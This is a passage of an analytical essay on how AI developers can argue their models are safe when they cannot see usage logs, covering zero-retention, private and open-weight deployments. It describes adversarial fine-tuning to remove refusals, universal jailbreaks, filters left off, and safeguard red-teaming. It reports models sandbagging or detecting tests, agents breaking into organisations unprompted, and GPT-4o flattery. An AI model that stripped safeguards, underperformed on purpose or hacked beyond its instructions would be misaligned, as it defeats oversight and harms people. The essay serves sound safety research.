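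AI companies can share evidence to connect pieces that mean little on their own, such as the parts of a harmful project that someone has divided among three companies. They would not have to exchange conversations, because a payment detail or an internet address linked to a serious alert might be enough.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its threat report with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It is also a founding member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that announced plans in 2026 to share information beyond its formal members. For publicly reported acts of violence or terrorism, Anthropic has a procedure in which staff look for harmful Claude outputs related to the event, watch the news for the attacker's identity, and coordinate with other companies. Working backwards from an event can reveal what filters missed, but only if someone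 kept the conversations. OpenAI, for example, found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account only after police released a name.

Government testers, like cloud companies, may hold evidence that the developer lacks. Anthropic gives eligible outside evaluators zero-retention settings, so the evaluators may have the only full record of a test. These settings protect the evaluators' methods, but the developer then learns what its model did only if the evaluators share their transcripts.

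Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a security researcher as an attacker and three others act on the warning, the researcher loses access to four services over one error. Companies can reduce this risk by sending the reasons for a warning and allowing appeals, though explaining a warning means disclosing more about the person.

In the table, "empty" means that the method currently gives the developer no evidence about that route.

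| Substitute | Developer's own app and API | Zero data retention | Cloud reseller | On-premises or classified network | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged incidents | Developer can run them | Tests live filters; anything more needs the customer's consent | Needs the host's permission | Only the customer can run them | Empty, except as a test of malware analysts |
| Two-list estimate | Possible | Possible if someone can match the cases | Possible if the host shares its list | Empty | At best a minimum for malware that names its model |
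| Usage summaries | Anthropic publishes some | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Outside reports and databases | Yes, and logs can confirm them | Yes, but usually hard to confirm | Yes, if the host helps to confirm them | Rare, mostly from whistleblowers or journalists | Main source, but often does not identify the model |
| Customer audits | Business customers only | Possible by contract | Possible by contract | Possible, though secrecy may limit the results | Employers can search their own machines; empty for private users |
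| Sharing | Yes | Alerts and account details | Depends on private contracts | Empty unless the customer agrees | Malware samples and reports of crimes |

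## Which safety arguments work without detecting incidents?

Even after trying every substitute for the missing record, a developer learns almost nothing about how people use its model on isolated networks and private laptops. A safety argument for those settings can't rely on someone noticing an incident. Arguments based on tests, limits on who can use the model, or protections separate from the model rely less on detection or don't need it at all.

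| Argument | Claim | Premises | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't give serious help with the harm | The test tasks resemble the harm, the testers got the model's best performance, and the tests missed no other way of causing harm | Test scores, compared with people's scores |
| Worst-case testing | Even a modified copy is not dangerous enough to matter | Attackers won't improve the model much more than the testers did | Scores after the developer has made the model as harmful as it can |
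| Tested safeguards | Getting past the safeguards takes more effort than attackers will spend | The hired attackers are as good as real ones, and the safeguards are on wherever the model runs | How long the hired attackers took |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned what an attacker needs | The developer removed the right material, and attackers can't easily put it back | Tests after further training |
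| Restricted access | The people who can use the model are unlikely to misuse it | Vetting works, and accounts and weights don't leak | Vetting records and security tests |
| Defences in society | Misuse won't cause serious harm even if it happens | The defences work against AI-assisted attacks and keep up with them | Exercises that test the defences |

Most of these arguments still hold under zero data retention (ZDR), and several are weaker under private hosting. Arguments that rely on safeguards or restricted access do not work at all after open release.

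### The model cannot do it

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that its model is unable to help with serious hacking. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model adds no unacceptable risk through familiar kinds of attack, and none through new kinds.
2. For familiar attacks, the developer picks the easiest ways in which the model might help. For example, it might help a technical non-expert attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could.
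3. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for that help. These are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
4. It measures how well people at each skill level do, and shows that the model does not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's score.
5. It shows that the testers got the best out of the model, with tools and extra training, and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

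The template also lists defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. For instance, a developer in a hurry to release might choose tasks that its model does badly on, or a hostile state might have better training data than the testers.

Steps 2 to 5 require no logs. But the template can't test for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so it relies on the developer to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case when something new appears, and take the system offline in an emergency. Even an inability argument therefore includes a premise about noticing incidents, and this premise is the most likely to fail on unseen routes. Under ZDR, the developer can still follow the news and share intelligence with other companies. If the model runs on a customer's private network, the developer can't take it offline. Goemans and colleagues name open models as a defeater because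 monitoring may not catch harm from downloaded copies in time.

The cyber version of this argument, that a model is unable to hack, no longer works for the leading models. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues could still describe attacks by AI systems acting on their own as speculative. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Claude models had broken into three other organisations, without anyone telling them to.

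The template also described it as very unlikely that a model of the time could underperform on purpose. Some models have since detected that they were being tested, so developers now need better evidence about whether models can underperform deliberately.

Inability arguments still work for weaker models and for some other harms. In February, Anthropic used one for Claude Sonnet 4 and older models, and Google DeepMind used one about covert scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

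### Making the model dangerous on purpose

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to consider what other people could turn the model into. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, who could train an existing model further but not build an equally good one from scratch.

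They attacked the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, in two ways. First they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none, which need not reduce its general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they gave it a web browser, specialist data and laboratory protocols in which another model had planted errors for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

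The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that were already available: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
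| Against o3 | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests, behind on the rest | Behind on the capture-the-flag tests |
| Against open-weight models | Generally the best, often by little | Not compared |
| Against people | Worse than experts at finding errors in protocols | No human baseline |
| Hardest test | Still short of experts after training aimed at the weakness | Zero on simulated networks without hints, as o3 also scored |
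| Outside check | SecureBio, a non-profit, found it about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 | None reported |

The researchers also tried other ways to improve the model's hacking, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75 percent of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model did not reach High in either field.

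This argument holds equally well under ZDR, on a private network and after open release, because it rests on the assumption that the worst users have the model and nobody is watching. The premise that needs the most scrutiny is that attackers won't do much better than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also wait for better techniques, since the weights will still be available in five years.

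*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on one test of practical biology knowledge. The best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

OpenAI did not give rival open-weight models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so it underestimated what attackers could do with them. This probably overstated the risk that gpt-oss added beyond those models, which is an error on the side of caution. But Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should also look at absolute risk, because a series of small increases could bring open models to a dangerous level.

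A developer that repeated the hacking tests on a 2026 model might well find evidence against release. In the UK AI Security Institute's long simulated attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model seven months older. The scores are not comparable with OpenAI's because the tests were different, but open models are clearly now well above zero.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which covers a family of fully open multilingual models, reports a less extensive test. The developers edited each candidate model's weights to suppress its refusals, tested the edited models and gave outside evaluators access to them. This corresponds to OpenAI's first attack without the second, so it measures capabilities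 the model already has but not those that further training could add.

The methods are also immature. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. Because of this uncertainty, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends a larger safety margin, with open-weight models counted as dangerous at lower test scores than closed ones. It also cites evidence that the gap between a model with and without safeguards grows with model size, so tests of the released version are more misleading for larger models.

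### Safeguards that outsiders have attacked

Clymer and colleagues consider a model that is dangerous without its safeguards. They ask how much the safeguards would slow down a novice, meaning someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Hired attackers try to get answers to a list of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each answer takes. The developer then estimates how many novices would still think a harmful project worth the time.

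Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that a harmful project takes 100 requests. A novice making five a day would finish in 20 days with an unprotected model. The hired attackers spend 30 days getting past the refusals and filters, and bans add another 50 because the novice has to keep opening new accounts, for a total of 100 days. Of the ten people a year who consider the project, eight would be willing to spend 20 days on it, four of those would be willing to spend 50, and one would be willing to spend 100.

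- With all the safeguards, the project takes 100 days and one person a year goes ahead.
- Without bans, it takes 50 days and four people go ahead.
- Without any safeguards, it takes 20 days and eight people go ahead.

A developer can do this calculation for each route because Clymer and colleagues test bans separately. In their main test, the system tells the hired attackers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score instead of banning them. A different team measures how hard it is to get a new account. Where bans don't work, the developer can leave out the added time.

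| Safeguard | Under ZDR | On a private network | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Works | Works unless the customer retrains the model | Users can remove it |
| Real-time filters | Work | Work if the customer installs them and leaves them on | Users can switch them off |
| Account bans and identity checks | Can work from the filters' results | Only the customer can do this | None |
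| Reports to the police after staff read the conversations | Rarely possible | Only the customer can do this | None |
| Fixing new weaknesses | Relies on paid attackers, public forums and whatever flagged text the contract lets the developer keep | Waits until someone installs the update | Reaches only people who choose the new version |
| Correcting the deployment within a month | Possible if the warning comes from the paid attackers | Depends on the customer | Impossible for existing copies |

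Refusals and filters don't need stored conversations, so most of this argument still holds under zero data retention (ZDR). The developer mainly loses the warnings it would have gotten from its logs. Clymer and colleagues have the hired attackers keep working after release, which can replace some of that information.

For a hosted model, the safety argument depends heavily on the hired attackers being at least as good as real novices. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying them well and giving them the resources a novice would have, including information about the safeguards. But people may no longer be the right comparison, because Anthropic's automated search for jailbreaks has already outperformed its human bug bounty entrants, and a novice might soon be able to buy a similar tool.

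The argument also assumes that the safeguards stay on. As evidence, Clymer and colleagues note that no outsider seems likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. That is reasonable for a developer's own API, but every user of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Insiders can also switch filters off by accident. In a case involving Anthropic's contractors, filters were off for 11 months.

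Clymer and colleagues' one-month deadline suits misuse that takes a long time. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to cross the limit after someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that works on almost any harmful request. They concede that the approach is harder to apply when a few requests are enough to cause harm, and the fraudster who wrote to the pensioner in the bank's name may have needed only one.

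Outside testing has become more systematic since 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters tested by people looking for a single method that works on eight harmful questions. An answer counts as a success if it scores at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI reports finding universal jailbreaks for two of the models it tested, and proposes a minimal standard that any frontier developer could meet with publicly known defences. It cautions that a model meeting this standard may still be insecure, since some attacks and kinds of harm are left out.

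### Knowledge the model never learned

Users can remove a model's refusals and get the withheld information, because the model still contains it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning such information by filtering out training text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters.

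The filter first checked documents for listed terms and let more than 90 percent through without further checks. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to remove. The whole process used less than 1 percent as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, about 8 percent of the main training text.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens, the word fragments that models read. This took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models resisted over ten times as much of this training as models whose developers had added protection after the original training, and the filtering did not make them worse at unrelated subjects. Ordinary further training did not bring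 the knowledge back, so a clinic that trains a filtered model on its own letters probably would not undo the protection by accident.

The protection is much weaker when the user supplies the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and a filtered model answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes dangerous material, prevented the model from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of defences worked against both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could find it without a model. That is a fair point about facts, but a model may also help a novice understand and use them.

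OpenAI got less encouraging results when it roughly halved several biology datasets before training gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology between gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model whose training data had not been reduced this way. Halving the data is a much milder step than trying to remove it, so this may not conflict with the more encouraging results. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole scientific fields, depending on how developers do it, but seems not to work for narrow scientific topics or for tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

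A successor method removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that this beats document filtering, works better as models get larger, and also withstands hostile training. But the tests covered only models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and the paper warns that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

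If the filtering worked, this argument holds wherever the model runs, because a copy on a laptop lacks the same knowledge as a copy on the developer's servers. But the argument also assumes that a model without the facts can't do harm, which is doubtful. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice and similar questions, which are weak evidence of whether the model could plan a project. Filtering also doesn't prevent the fraud against the pensioner, since any model that can write a polite letter can write the fraudster's message.

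Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) points out that data on pathogens also helps with vaccines, and that removing all such material would make a model much less useful to scientists and doctors.

### Who gets access, and what protects everyone else

Instead of changing the model, developers can restrict who uses it by verifying identities, giving some customers more capabilities than others, or releasing it in stages. Vetting happens before use and doesn't require the developer to keep conversations, so this safety argument still works under zero data retention (ZDR). It may also be the best argument available for a model on an isolated network. It usually fails when someone other than the approved person uses the account, which Anthropic has seen happen with stolen enterprise credentials.

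This argument doesn't work for open release, because everyone gets the model at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests intermediate options for models of tolerable but significant risk, which could go to vetted researchers first, or to approved users through controlled downloads. *Beyond the Binary* also proposes tiers of release, with the developer withholding any model that it can't release safely. These options keep some benefits of openness, but a controlled download becomes an open release once an approved user shares the file.

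Researchers have also looked for ways to let people run a model without giving them all of it. Casper and colleagues describe keeping part of a model on the developer's servers, tying the model to particular hardware, and encrypting it so that it works only with the developer's help. Current encryption methods can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, over a hundred times fewer than the small models in *Deep Ignorance*. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the part kept on the developer's servers.

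Defences in society reduce the damage from attacks whether or not the attacker used AI. A company that makes DNA to order can check each order for dangerous sequences, and a hospital can fix the weaknesses in its network. In the pensioner's case, a bank that held large unusual payments for a day and telephoned the customer might have saved her money. Clymer and colleagues leave such measures out of their safety case but note that they would fit into it by lowering either the chance that an attack succeeds or the harm from a successful attack.

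The argument that society can absorb the risk doesn't depend on the route either, but the developer has the least control over whether it holds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the risk a society can absorb as part of the threshold for release, so the same model could be acceptable in a well-protected country and not elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, though, so the developer would have to consider the least protected places it could reach. The developer can also argue that open models make society safer overall because defenders can use them too. For that to be true, defenders have to adapt faster than attackers, which is hard to show in advance. Exercises such as placing test orders with DNA suppliers could provide evidence, but a developer usually can't run them alone.

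### Rewriting an argument from silence

Suppose a developer reasons as follows:

1. Nobody has found serious misuse of our model.
2. So our safeguards are sufficient.

The absence of observed misuse would be a poor argument that safeguards work, even if the developer noticed every incident. Nobody may have tried to misuse the model, or it may have been no help to those who did.

A better version needs a specific claim, because different harms need different evidence. Suppose a developer claims that, over the next six months, offering its model will add little to the risk that a novice working alone obtains a known kind of biological weapon. Its tests showed that the model could help, so the developer can't argue that the model is unable to. It then makes its case for each route separately.

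| Route | Evidence the developer uses | What it does not count | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app and logged API | Attacks by hired outsiders, tests of bans, and a clean record adjusted for a detection probability measured with staged incidents | Silence about kinds of misuse it never staged | Added risk is low |
| ZDR customers | The same attacks on a ZDR account, regular test requests to confirm that the filters are on, and vetting | The clean record, and any safeguard that needs staff to read unflagged conversations | Low, if the hired attackers are as good as real ones and few accounts are stolen |
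| Cloud reseller | The same attacks through the reseller's service | The reseller's own monitoring, unless a contract requires it to report misuse | Low, with less confidence |
| Customer's private network | Vetting, and tests of the version the customer received | Any detection, bans or updates | Low only if the customer is trustworthy |
| Downloaded weights | Worst-case tests, any filtering of training data, and defences in society | Every safeguard a user can remove, and any detection | No claim about safeguards. At most, the model adds little to what existing tools already allow |

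The conclusion gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. For the logged API, the developer can still claim that the safeguards are sufficient against novices. On a private network, the developer is mostly claiming that the customer is honest. For downloaded weights, the developer can't rely on safeguards and can only compare the model with other tools. If the worst-case tests showed that a modified copy helped novices substantially more than those tools do, that argument would fail too, and the developer should not publish the weights.

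The developer also can't average across the routes, because an attacker will choose the easiest one available. In the earlier example, the project takes 100 days on the logged API, and one person a year goes ahead. If the same weights are on a public website, the project takes 20 days and eight people a year go ahead. Those eight include the person who would have used the API, so improving the API's safeguards further would change almost nothing. Such improvements would matter only if the downloaded version lacked the dangerous ability, for example because the developer published a smaller model.

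*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. For the hosted routes, the developer can review its claim after six months and change the service if necessary. It can never take the downloaded copies out of service, so the claim in the last row of the table would have to hold for as long as people use them.

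A complete safety argument would also include the conditions that would defeat it. The developer should be able to learn of as many of these conditions as possible without waiting for an incident.

| What would defeat the argument | Routes affected | How the developer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a universal jailbreak | All hosted routes | Hired attackers, bug bounties and public forums |
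| The filters are off for some users | All hosted routes | Regular test requests through every route |
| Criminals start using stolen ZDR accounts | ZDR | Changes in volume and timing, or the customer's own alerts |
| A private customer breaks its promises | Private network | An audit or a whistleblower, if at all |
| New training methods make a modified copy much more dangerous | Downloaded weights | Repeating the worst-case tests with current methods |
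| Thieves take the weights of a hosted model | All of them | The developer's security logs |
| People find a harmful use that nobody tested | All of them | Its own logged routes, or victims and journalists |

A developer that learns of a new jailbreak can restrict access while it strengthens its filters. If it learns that a better training method has made its old open-weight model dangerous, it can only publish a warning, support outside defences and hold back the next release.

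This version takes far more work than the original and reaches a narrower conclusion, covering one kind of harm, one kind of attacker and six months. A developer might fairly object that nobody can write such a case for every possible misuse of a general-purpose model. The developer could start with the few worst harms and acknowledge relying on partial evidence for the rest.

### What tests before release miss

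The main objection to these arguments is that testers look only for harms they have thought of. OpenAI's staff had no procedure for agents that turned a software service into a message board, and outsiders found the flattery in GPT-4o's 2025 update only after its release. If developers stopped learning from use, they would miss such problems, and their safety arguments would rest on untested assumptions about the world.

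This objection is right, and the worst-case tests don't resolve it. OpenAI could train gpt-oss to be better at hacking because it knew hacking was a danger, but it could not do the same for a harm nobody had identified. Filtering has the same limit, since somebody has to decide which knowledge to remove.

Field evidence can also correct excessive caution. Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious assumptions where the evidence is uncertain, but warn that too much caution makes evaluations "cry wolf" and burdens companies unnecessarily. If hired attackers need 30 days to get past the filters, real attackers might need 3 days or 300. A developer that never sees real attempts can't tell which, and may hold back a model that would have been safe to release. That would hurt, among others, hospitals that need to run a model on their own computers.

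Staged release can reduce this drawback, and Casper and colleagues recommend it partly because it can reveal unexpected uses before the weights are public. As an invented example, suppose that a harmful use nobody predicted occurs once in a million uses, and that the developer first offers the model through its own API for 10 million uses. Ten cases would occur on average. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of noticing each case, it would have about a 92 percent chance of noticing at least one. The API stage would not reveal uses that depend on a modified copy of the model.

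Developers of open-weight models can also use abuse of comparable closed models to infer how people may be misusing downloaded ones, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests. If Anthropic or OpenAI publicly reports a new kind of fraud it has found in its logs, the developer of an open-weight model should assume that fraudsters are trying the same thing with its model, and test whether the model helps them.

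A safety argument can therefore use field evidence without relying on an absence of reports. A credible report of harm should count against the argument whatever route it came from, while an absence of reports should count in its favour only where the developer has measured its chance of noticing harm. This difference is fair to the developer because a confirmed report is evidence however it arrived, whereas a route that sends no reports would produce none whether or not harm had occurred.

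Failing to detect incidents is still most harmful for downloaded weights. If people find a new harmful use for a model they run on their own computers, the developer will probably hear about it late, from a victim or the police. It can then use what it learns only to make its next model safer or to inform defences that others have to build.
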